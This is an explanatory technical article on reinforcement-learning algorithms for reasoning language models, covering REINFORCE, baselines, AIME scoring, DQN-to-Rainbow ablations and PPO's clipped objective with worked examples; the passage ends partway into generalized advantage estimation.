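# Reinforcement learning algorithms for reasoning models, from PPO to GRPO and its variants

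## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason and how a gain is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Since 2024, AI developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working, sometimes thousands of words of it, before giving an answer. OpenAI's o1 drew attention to the approach in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that others could copy. It reported that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, had raised one model's score on a high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

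The algorithms behind such runs are based on PPO, a general-purpose method from 2017. DeepSeek used GRPO, a variant that needs less compute. Researchers have been modifying GRPO since then, usually reporting a gain of a few points for each change. To judge those gains, readers need to know what the algorithm does and what the points measure.

### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule for choosing actions a *policy*, and a complete answer sampled from it during training a *rollout*.

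Lambert's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on training language models, uses the example question "What is the sum of all primes below 20?" Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for this question. A checking program extracts the final number from each and compares it with the correct answer, 77. If one rollout ends in 77 and the other three do not, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the rollout's *advantage*, which is +0.75 for the correct rollout and −0.25 for each of the others. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that every token in the correct rollout becomes slightly more probable in its context and every token in the others becomes slightly less probable.

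This is crude because a wrong rollout may contain nine sound steps and one mistake, and the algorithm makes all ten less likely. Sound steps become more likely overall only because they appear more often in rollouts with right answers, and it takes a great many rollouts for that difference to show. In one experiment in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), each of the 500 training steps used 256 problems with 16 rollouts apiece, for a total of about two million rollouts to train one fairly small model of 7 billion parameters.

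The model also learns nothing from a problem when all its rollouts are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. The *backbone*, the model from which training starts, must therefore already succeed some of the time. Lambert gives this as one reason the method became popular when it did, since several teams' results suggest that models were too weak for it before about 2024.

### Rewards that a program can check

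Earlier reinforcement learning on chatbots took its reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Reasoning models mostly learn from a *verifiable reward*, a score that a program computes by checking the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the practice its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and defined the reward as a fixed positive number for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For code, the checker runs the program, so a function that should return the tenth Fibonacci number passes if it returns 55. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, database lookups and games as suitable domains. *ReSyn* (2026) notes that some developers also give a small extra reward for putting the answer in the required format.

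A checker of this kind is harder to exploit than a reward model trained on human preferences, but it catches only the errors it tests for. Code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats as the method's one failure mode. Similarly, in mathematics, a rollout that reaches the correct answer of 77 through faulty arithmetic earns the same reward as one with a sound derivation.

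### The REINFORCE gradient and the baseline

Given a prompt $x$, a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces a rollout $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the rollout receives a reward $R$. The goal of training is to find the $\theta$ that maximizes the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. The usual method is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. But the checker has no gradient to follow, because it only tests whether an answer equals 77.

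REINFORCE, the algorithm that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, differentiates the probabilities instead. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient for a given prompt becomes

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R \, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

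The right-hand side is an average over rollouts drawn from the policy, so sampling rollouts is enough to estimate it. $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in parameter space that makes a rollout more probable, and $R$ scales the step in that direction. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same $R$ multiplies the gradient for every token.

The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten gets nine pushes in partly conflicting directions and no information at all from its one failure. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, usually an estimate of the expected reward. Two lines show what this does, with $s$ standing for the length of the vector $\nabla \log \pi$:

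$$\mathbb{E}[\, b \, \nabla \log \pi \,] = b \sum_y \pi \, \nabla \log \pi = b \, \nabla \sum_y \pi = b \, \nabla 1 = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2 s^2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2 s^2] - 2b \, \mathbb{E}[R s^2] + b^2 \, \mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

The first line says that the baseline adds nothing on average, because probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, spell out the condition: $b$ may depend on the prompt and on other rollouts, but not on the rollout whose reward it adjusts. (The four-rollout average above breaks the condition, since it includes each rollout's own reward. The only effect, as Han and Hu show, is to shrink the gradient by a constant factor.)

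The baseline doesn't change the mean of the estimate, so the variance depends on $b$ only through the expression in the second line, which *KL for a KL* (2026) describes as a convex quadratic in $b$. The variance is lowest at $b^* = \mathbb{E}[R s^2] / \mathbb{E}[s^2]$, a weighted average of the reward, and any baseline between zero and $2b^*$ gives a lower variance than no baseline.

If right and wrong rollouts have about the same $s$, then $b^*$ is the average reward. For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, this baseline reduces the expression from $p$ to $p(1-p)$, up to a constant factor. The reduction is a factor of 10 at $p = 0.9$ but only 10% at $p = 0.1$, so the baseline helps most on problems the policy can nearly always solve.

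The assumption about $s$ matters. Suppose a toy policy of the kind Williams analyzed, with two possible answers and one logistic parameter, chooses the right answer 90% of the time. Its best baseline is 0.1, and subtracting the average reward of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 64 compared with using no baseline. Williams proved that baselines do not bias the gradient estimate but left open which one to use. In 2001, Weaver and Tao's *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* identified the long-run average reward as the best constant baseline in the limiting case where the gradient estimate has no bias. For language models, Hao and colleagues assume that $s^2$ grows in proportion to rollout length, which makes $b^*$ an average reward weighted by rollout length.

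### Scoring on AIME: mean@k and pass@k

DeepSeek's figures are for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and most papers on these algorithms report scores on it. AIME has 30 problems a year, split between two 15-problem exams. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily check it.

On a test of thirty problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the same model scores differently on each run because the policy draws its tokens at random. Researchers therefore sample $k$ answers to each problem and report the share of all answers that are correct, called *mean@k* or, in many papers, pass@1. With one answer per problem, random sampling alone can give the score a standard error of up to 9 points. With 16 answers per problem, the maximum falls to 2.3 points, which is still as large as many published improvements. Sampling more answers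 does not reduce the variation between training runs.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. Suppose one policy solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a mean@16 of 50%, but the pass@16 of the former is close to 100% and that of the latter is 50%. To estimate pass@k for a problem with less noise, researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ right ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size $k$ contains at least one of them:

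$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 right answers out of 16, this gives 25% for $k = 1$ and 73% for $k = 4$.

A change to the algorithm can move the two scores in opposite directions or move only one of them, so a reader who sees a single score may misjudge the change. Hao and colleagues compared using fresh rollouts for every update with spreading each batch over two updates. On AIME 2025, fresh rollouts raised mean@16 from 36.2% to 38.4% and lowered pass@16 from 66.7% to 62.7%. Both differences are small, amounting to about ten more correct answers out of 480 and about one fewer problem solved at least once. When they replaced GRPO's baseline with their own length-weighted one, mean@16 on AIME 2025 hardly moved (50.2% against 50.0%), while pass@16 rose from 81.3% to 85.3%.

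### Three ways to size an improvement

Even once the test score is settled, a gain can be measured in three ways, because scores depend on how much compute a run uses. The first is the number of points a new technique adds when both recipes get the same compute. The second is the compute it saves in reaching a given score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this second measure, defining algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of capability. It estimates that the training time needed to match the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. The third measure is how much the technique raises the *ceiling*, the score that a recipe approaches as compute grows without limit.

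The table below uses invented numbers. Each recipe follows the curve score $= A \cdot C / (C + h)$, where $C$ is compute in thousands of GPU-hours, $A$ is the ceiling and $h$ is the compute at which the recipe reaches half its ceiling. The ordinary recipe has $A = 60$ and $h = 10$. The speed trick halves $h$. The ceiling trick raises $A$ to 70 but also raises $h$ to 13.3, so the score rises more slowly at first.

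| Recipe | Score at 10 | Score at 90 | Compute to reach 30 | Compute to reach 54 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 54 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Speed trick | 40 | 56.8 | 5 | 45 | 60 |
| Ceiling trick | 30 | 61 | 10 | 45 | 70 |

A team testing at a compute budget of 10 would report a gain of ten points from the speed trick and none from the ceiling trick. A team testing at 90 would report three points from the speed trick and seven from the ceiling trick. Both tricks halve the compute needed to reach a score of 54, so they are equally good by that measure. But the speed trick doesn't raise the ceiling, and its gain in points shrinks toward zero as compute increases.

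A gain in points is the easiest of these figures to obtain, because it needs only one pair of runs. Estimating a ceiling requires long runs and a curve fitted to their results, and the ceiling depends on the backbone and the test as much as on the algorithm. According to Lambert, citing the developers of a model called MiMo, the share of mathematics and code in a model's earlier training limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

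Gains measured in percentage points are also hard to compare over time. Going from 30% to 35% removes one fourteenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. As scores rise, equally good ideas can add fewer points because fewer are left to gain.

### The fishing-out hypothesis

The idea that a field uses up its best discoveries first comes from the economics of growth. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, models the output of research as

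$$\dot{A} = \nu \, L_A \, A^{\phi},$$

where $A$ is now the stock of knowledge, $\dot{A}$ the new knowledge produced per unit of time, $L_A$ the number of researchers and $\nu$ a constant. When $\phi$ is positive, past discoveries make each researcher more productive. When $\phi$ is negative they make each researcher less productive; with $\phi = -1$, doubling the stock halves what one researcher adds. Jones compares the negative case to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. The most obvious ideas go first. Economists call this *fishing-out*.

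The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace grew more than 18-fold from the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper finds that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of the study, which used data from China and Germany and agreed with the original.

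These figures do not quite establish fishing-out. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so their measure of productivity equals $\nu A^{\phi - 1}$ in Jones's model and declines whenever $\phi$ is below 1, even when $\phi$ is positive and past discoveries still help. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, estimated the relationship directly for US firms and found that a larger stock of knowledge went with more new knowledge. They accept that research productivity has declined but look for another cause.

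Whether progress in reinforcement learning looks steady also depends on the units used to measure it. If each new trick halves the compute needed, progress is steady in proportional terms, even if each adds fewer points on AIME than the one before. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects AI research in general to get harder, as research in other fields has, but considers it unclear whether the slowdown has begun or whether AI systems that help with the research will raise productivity first.

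The fishing-out hypothesis predicts less gain per unit of research effort, and the number of papers is a poor measure of effort. Suppose a typical paper once took ten months of work and added five points, and now takes thirty months and adds five. Gain per paper is unchanged, but gain per month has fallen by two thirds, as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose instead that coding assistants and shared software cut the work to one month and the typical paper adds one point. Gain per paper has then fallen by four fifths, but gain per month has doubled. The second case is plausible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's work on a gap between production and progress, in which publications have multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat.

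Cunningham and colleagues count the compute spent on experiments, along with human labor, as an input to algorithmic research. One long reinforcement learning run can cost more than the salary of the person who designed it. A paper that reports a two-point gain rarely records how many failed ideas came before it or what they cost to try.

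## Deep reinforcement learning from DQN to Rainbow and after, 2013 to 2024

The fishing-out hypothesis is easier to judge for an older algorithm such as Deep Q-Networks (DQN), because researchers have had years to re-test the improvements to it. DeepMind introduced DQN in 2013 to play Atari 2600 video games, and researchers went on to publish many additions to it. In 2017 a DeepMind team combined six of them under the name Rainbow, and other groups then checked which of the six mattered.

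DQN trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, then takes the action with the highest prediction. REINFORCE and the methods that train reasoning models instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so most fixes to DQN don't transfer to language models. DQN's history is still useful for understanding how gains from separate improvements add up, and where progress came from once researchers had combined the obvious ones.

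### How DQN learns

The agent, as researchers call the program that plays, sees the last four screen images $s$ and chooses a joystick action $a$. Its network outputs a number $q(s,a)$ for every action, which is a prediction of the total future reward, with each further step of delay reducing a reward's weight by 1% (a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$). Nobody knows the correct totals, so DQN builds a training target partly from its own predictions. If the action brought a reward $r$ and led to a new screen $s'$, training reduces

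$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{q}(s', a') - q(s,a) \right)^2.$$

Suppose the network predicts a value of 9 for an action. The action then earns 1 point and leads to a screen where the best action has a predicted value of 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the update moves the prediction from 9 toward 10.9.

The bar over $\bar{q}$ marks the *target network*, a copy of the network. DQN updates this copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between updates. DQN also keeps the last million transitions (screen, action, reward, next screen) in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. To explore, it takes random actions, all of the time at first and 10% of the time after the first 4 million frames.

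### The six additions

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, chose additions that each address a different fault in this procedure.

*Double Q-learning* corrects a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The target uses the maximum of several uncertain predictions, and the highest prediction is often too high. If two actions are both worth 10 and the network independently predicts 9 or 11 for each with equal chance, the larger prediction averages 10.5. Double Q-learning picks the action with the current network but takes its value from the target network, which is less likely to overestimate the same action.

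DQN samples the buffer uniformly, so it spends much of its training on transitions it already predicts well. *Prioritized replay* instead samples each transition in proportion to its last prediction error raised to a power. Hessel and colleagues used a power of 0.5, so a transition with four times the error is sampled twice as often. One weakness is that the method keeps sampling transitions with random outcomes, because they still produce errors after the network has learned all it can from them.

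In many game states the choice of action hardly matters, as when the ball in Pong is moving away from the paddle. DQN still learns a separate value for every action. A *dueling network* has one branch that estimates the value $v$ of the state and another that estimates the advantage of each action over the average action. It adds the two to get the value of each action. Every transition updates the estimate of $v$, which all the actions share.

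*Multi-step returns* address slow learning from delayed rewards. With DQN's target, information about a reward reaches earlier states one step at a time. A multi-step target adds up the next $n$ actual rewards, then uses the network's prediction for the rest. A larger $n$ makes the target less sensitive to errors in that prediction but more sensitive to randomness in the game. Hessel and colleagues tried 1, 3 and 5 and chose 3.

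DQN predicts only the average return of each action, so it gives the same value to an action that always returns 5 and one that returns 0 or 10 with equal odds. C51, a version of *distributional learning*, assigns a probability to each of 51 possible returns between −10 and +10. The agent still chooses the action with the highest mean, so any benefit has to come from the network learning better from the more detailed target.

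*Noisy networks* are meant for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where random moves almost never produce the long series of correct actions needed to earn the first reward. They add noise to the network's weights instead of choosing random actions, and they learn how large the noise should be. The network can then become predictable in familiar states while still exploring in others.

### Single gains and the combined gain

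Hessel and colleagues evaluated Rainbow on 57 Atari games. A full run on one game covered 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at normal speed, and took about ten days on one GPU. To compare games, they used the *human-normalized score*, which is 0% for random play and 100% for a human expert. They reported the median across games because a few scores far above human level dominate the mean.

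The table gives these medians for two kinds of test. In the no-op test, each game begins with a random number of frames of inaction, up to 30. In the human-start test, each game begins from a position that a human expert reached, which shows how much an agent depends on situations from its own play. The published versions of prioritized replay and dueling networks already included double Q-learning, so the table gives their gains relative to the double Q-learning row and all other gains relative to DQN.

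| Agent | No-op starts | Gain | Human starts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | | 68% | |
| DQN + double Q-learning | 117% | +38 | 110% | +42 |
| Double + prioritized replay | 140% | +23 | 128% | +18 |
| Double + dueling network | 151% | +34 | 117% | +7 |
| DQN + noisy networks | 118% | +39 | 102% | +34 |
| DQN + distributional learning | 164% | +85 | 125% | +57 |
| Rainbow (all six) | 223% | +144 | 153% | +85 |

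In the no-op test, the gains from the five improvements tested separately add up to 219 points. Rainbow gained 144, about two-thirds of that, even though it also includes multi-step returns, which Hessel and colleagues did not test alone. With human starts, the separate gains add up to 158 points and Rainbow gained 85, just over half. If the gains were expected to multiply instead, the five improvements would have raised DQN's no-op score by a factor of 7.1, but Rainbow raised it by a factor of 2.8.

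These sums are rough because some rows come from earlier publications and others from new runs, and because medians need not add up even when the gains on each game do. The combination also looks better when measured by how much data it needs. Rainbow matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames, less than 4% of a full run, and passed the best of the other agents after 44 million.

### What happened when Hessel and colleagues removed each part

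Hessel and colleagues also retrained Rainbow with one component removed at a time, a leave-one-out method that researchers later applied to language models. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step returns hurt performance the most, and full Rainbow beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning had the next largest effect, though the agent fell behind only after the first 40 million frames. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score but helped slightly in some games. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning made little difference to the median.

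This ranking differs greatly from the one in the table. Prioritized replay gave the smallest gain on its own in the no-op test but was one of the two most valuable parts of Rainbow. Double Q-learning added 38 points to plain DQN but almost nothing to Rainbow.

Hessel and colleagues suggest that C51 explains why double Q-learning added little to Rainbow. C51 cannot represent returns above 10, and the actual returns in their runs were often higher, so Rainbow's predictions were already too low. This limit may offset the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. If so, C51 made double Q-learning redundant in Rainbow, which testing either method alone would not have shown.

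### The problem of few runs

All these comparisons depend on how much scores vary between identical runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that the original Rainbow results came from a single run. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows about two hours of play per game, which let them see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. Conclusions drawn from a single median score often did not hold once they accounted for the variation between runs.

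The median is part of the difficulty. With 57 games, it is the score on the 29th-ranked game, so a lucky run on one or two middling games can change it, while scoring zero on the 28 lowest-ranked games would not. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend reporting a confidence interval and the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

They also applied their methods to results from full 200-million-frame runs. The interval for distributional learning alone overlapped with the interval for DQN trained with Adam, a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). This casts doubt on the largest single gain in the table. The 79% for DQN comes from an earlier publication, whereas Hessel and colleagues trained the distributional version themselves with Adam, so some of the 85-point gain may come from the optimizer.

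The gain from the whole combination is much more reliable. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. On a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile score was 49, while DQN's 95th-percentile score was 28. A single run of each would almost always have shown that Rainbow was better.

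The effect of a single component is harder to measure. The medians of the two agents differ by 33 points, or between five and six points per component if one divides the gain evenly. For an average game, the middle 90% of Rainbow's runs spanned 14 points. Averaging over 57 games removes much of this noise, but measuring a component's effect in a particular game takes many more runs than most papers have used.

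### Re-tests with small tasks and small budgets

Few groups had the computing power to repeat the original experiment. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) estimated that convincing evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU-hours, or five runs of five days on each of the 57 games, not counting the tuning of its settings. They instead repeated the study on problems that need much less computation: four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 100 runs each, and five miniature Atari games with 10 runs each. They had first tried 10 runs on the control tasks, but the results were too noisy to support any conclusion.

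Combining all six components still gave the best agent overall. Distributional learning helped less reliably than it did on full Atari. Adding it to DQN lowered scores on some tasks, and removing it from Rainbow raised scores on others.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also tested DQN's pairing of the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, with the RMSProp optimizer. Most papers had copied this choice without testing it. Replacing the Huber loss with the plain squared error made DQN much better on every small task, and sometimes better than full Rainbow. On 60 full Atari games, the squared error with the Adam optimizer clearly beat the original pairing. The result may depend on other design choices, since *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) found no benefit from the squared error in its version of Rainbow. Details of this kind also turned out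 to matter for PPO.

Schmidt and Schmied tried to match Rainbow's performance with far less data. They replaced DQN's small image-processing network with Impala, a larger and deeper one, made each training batch eight times larger, and quadrupled the learning rate. They also added spectral normalization, a technique from image generation that keeps any one layer from amplifying its input too much. After 10 million frames and 7.5 hours on one GPU, their agent reached a median score of 206%. The original Rainbow reached 231% after 200 million frames, and Schmidt and Schmied estimate that it had reached about 70% after 10 million.

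None of these changes altered what the algorithm predicted. Schmidt and Schmied removed distributional learning, which made no significant difference over 10 million frames. That is consistent with its benefit appearing only after 40 million. They also cite an experiment by Gogianu and colleagues in which distributional DQN with spectral normalization did about as well as full Rainbow, so this one stabilizing technique could apparently replace Rainbow's other five additions.

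Their study also shows how evaluation rules affect scores. Atari researchers commonly save a copy of the agent every million frames and report the best copy's score. A run of 200 million frames therefore has twenty times as many chances at a lucky result as a run of 10 million. When Schmidt and Schmied saved copies twice as often, the agent's apparent performance rose about 10% with no change in training.

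### Beyond the Rainbow

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025; first released in November 2024) repeated Rainbow's approach with six newer changes. Its agent, BTR, uses the Impala network and spectral normalization. It replaces C51 with a distributional method that has no fixed range of returns, and its "Munchausen" targets add a bonus for actions the agent already gives a high probability. The other two changes, a pooling layer that shrinks the network and 64 copies of the game running in parallel, mainly save computing time. BTR trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a desktop PC and reaches an interquartile mean of 7.4 over 60 games, where 1.0 is human level.

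In the leave-one-out tests, which used five games and four runs, the larger network had the biggest effect, which Clark and colleagues put at +142%. BTR scored 7.7 on these games, so the +142% implies a score of about 3.2 without the larger network. Rainbow with only this borrowed component added scored 6.3, more than 80% of BTR's score, though Clark and colleagues stress that it still fell short.

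The other changes seem to need the larger network before they help much. Full Rainbow, according to the same paper, scored 3.6 on these five games, slightly more than BTR without the larger network. If the figures are comparable, BTR's changes helped more in combination than separately, the opposite of what happened in Rainbow. This is weak evidence, because the Rainbow score comes from different code and BTR's two time-saving changes lower its score.

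The size of BTR's improvement over Rainbow depends heavily on which version of Rainbow is the baseline. Clark and colleagues compare BTR's 7.4 with a Rainbow score of 1.9. The individual game scores behind the 1.9 closely match those of a compact version of Rainbow, which omits double Q-learning, dueling and noisy networks. On the five test games, BTR's score is six times that of the compact version but only about twice that of full Rainbow. BTR's score also depends on the rules of the test. Giving BTR a signal when it loses a life raised its five-game score from 7.7 to 12.2, which is more than the combined gain from all of BTR's changes to Rainbow except the larger network.

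### Whether gains shrank or moved

Clark and colleagues compare several generations of Atari agents on one scale. The table below includes M-IQN, which combines the Munchausen targets with the newer distributional method but keeps a small network. MEME and Dreamer-v3 are much larger systems.

| Agent | First released | Frames per game | Interquartile mean (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015 version) | February 2015 | 200 million | 0.77 |
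| Rainbow (compact) | October 2017 | 200 million | 1.85 |
| M-IQN | 2020 | 200 million | 2.18 |
| Fast Rainbow | 2021 | 10 million | about 2.8 |
| MEME | 2022 | 200 million | 9.6 |
| Dreamer-v3 | January 2023 | 200 million | 9.6 |
| BTR | November 2024 | 200 million | 7.4 |

Changes to the learning rule alone do seem to have brought less after 2017. Rainbow's score is 2.4 times DQN's, while M-IQN added only 18% over the next three years, and Agarwal and colleagues found that its confidence interval overlapped with Rainbow's. (The fast Rainbow figure is not strictly comparable, because that agent received information about lost lives and some games are missing.)

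How much progress slowed after Rainbow depends on which agents one counts. The score grew by about 40% a year from DQN to Rainbow. From Rainbow to BTR it grew by about 21% a year, but from Rainbow to Dreamer-v3 it grew by about 37%. Dreamer-v3 has 200 million parameters, compared with BTR's 2.9 million, and needs more than eight times as much GPU time. Some systems also used far more data. Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, trained on 90 billion frames.

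These growth rates favor the later period because they start from the compact version of Rainbow. They also don't account for research effort. Obando-Ceron and Castro describe a dramatic increase in the number of reinforcement learning papers after DQN, so progress per paper probably fell even where progress per year did not. Clark and colleagues list a dozen other changes and settings that either didn't improve BTR or made it worse, such as a different activation function and a gradually falling learning rate. Soon after submitting the paper, they found that layer normalization, another standard technique, raised the five-game score from 7.7 to 8.2.

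A simple version of fishing-out, in which the easiest improvements are found first, does not fit this history well. The Impala network dates from 2018, a year after Rainbow, and was built from a design that image-recognition researchers had published in 2016. For years, many researchers working on Atari agents kept DQN's small three-layer network while they refined the learning rule. This made their comparisons fairer, but they were not testing the part of the system with the most room for improvement.

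## PPO and the code details behind its results, 2017 to 2023

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI released in 2017, is the algorithm that GRPO and most later methods for reasoning models modify. It became a standard choice for training simulated robots and video game players, and later chatbots. PPO's code contained many changes that its paper barely mentioned, and later studies attributed much of PPO's advantage over its predecessor to these changes.

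### From the importance ratio to the clipped objective

REINFORCE can use a batch of rollouts for only one update, because its gradient is an average over rollouts from the current policy and the update changes that policy. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO makes several updates with each batch.

Let $s$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $a$ the next token, $A$ its advantage, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that sampled the batch. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}$ turns an average over the new policy into an average over the old one:

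$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\, A = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[\rho A], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The fraction $\rho$ is the *importance ratio*. If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the new policy would pick it 1.5 times as often, so its advantage is weighted by a ratio of 1.5. The gradient of $\rho A$ is $\rho A \nabla \log \pi_\theta$. Before the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient equals the REINFORCE gradient with the advantage in place of the reward.

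The identity holds exactly for one token in a given context, but the contexts also come from the old policy, so the estimate gets worse as the policy moves away. Maximizing $\rho A$ also gives the optimizer a reason to keep raising a good token's probability all the way to 1. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), dealt with this by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new policies. Enforcing that limit takes expensive second-order calculations. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with a simpler objective:

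$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min\big( \rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A \big) \right]$$

The clip function moves any ratio outside the band to the nearest edge. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

### When the gradient vanishes

The table works through the possible cases, with advantages of +1 and −1.

| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho A$ | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
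|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 (inside) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the probability |
| +1 | 1.5 (above) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.5 (below) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.9 (inside) | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 (below) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.5 (above) | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers the probability |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio has left the band in the direction that the advantage favors. A token with a positive advantage that has become less likely, or one with a negative advantage that has become more likely, still gets a correcting gradient.

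Clipping therefore removes a gradient but does not limit how far the ratio can move. At a ratio of 1, the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient, so one large step can take the ratio from 1 to 1.5. After that, the objective does not pull the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the same parameters. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the largest ratios in their PPO runs on a simulated humanoid robot consistently exceeded the $1+\epsilon$ bound, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

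The clipping range also affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, while a token at 0.01 loses its gradient once it reaches 0.012. Asymmetric clipping later addressed this difference. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* that clipping does nothing if each batch supplies only one update, because every ratio is then exactly 1.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one. On 49 Atari games, PPO's advantage was mostly in how fast it learned.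 It had the best average score over the whole of training on 30 games, but ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the best final score on 28, against 19 for PPO.

### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network trained alongside the policy. The critic's output $V(s_t)$ predicts the reward still to come, given the text before token $t$. For a verifiable reward of 0 or 1, it amounts to an estimated chance of success. The change in this estimate from one token to the next, plus any reward received on the way, is

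$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these changes into an advantage for each action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose a rollout has three steps and ends in a wrong answer, so its reward is 0. The critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, 0.7 after it, and 0.2 after the second step, which contains the mistake. With $\gamma = 1$, the advantages are as follows.

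| Step | $V$ before the step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.7 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| 3 (wrong answer) | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

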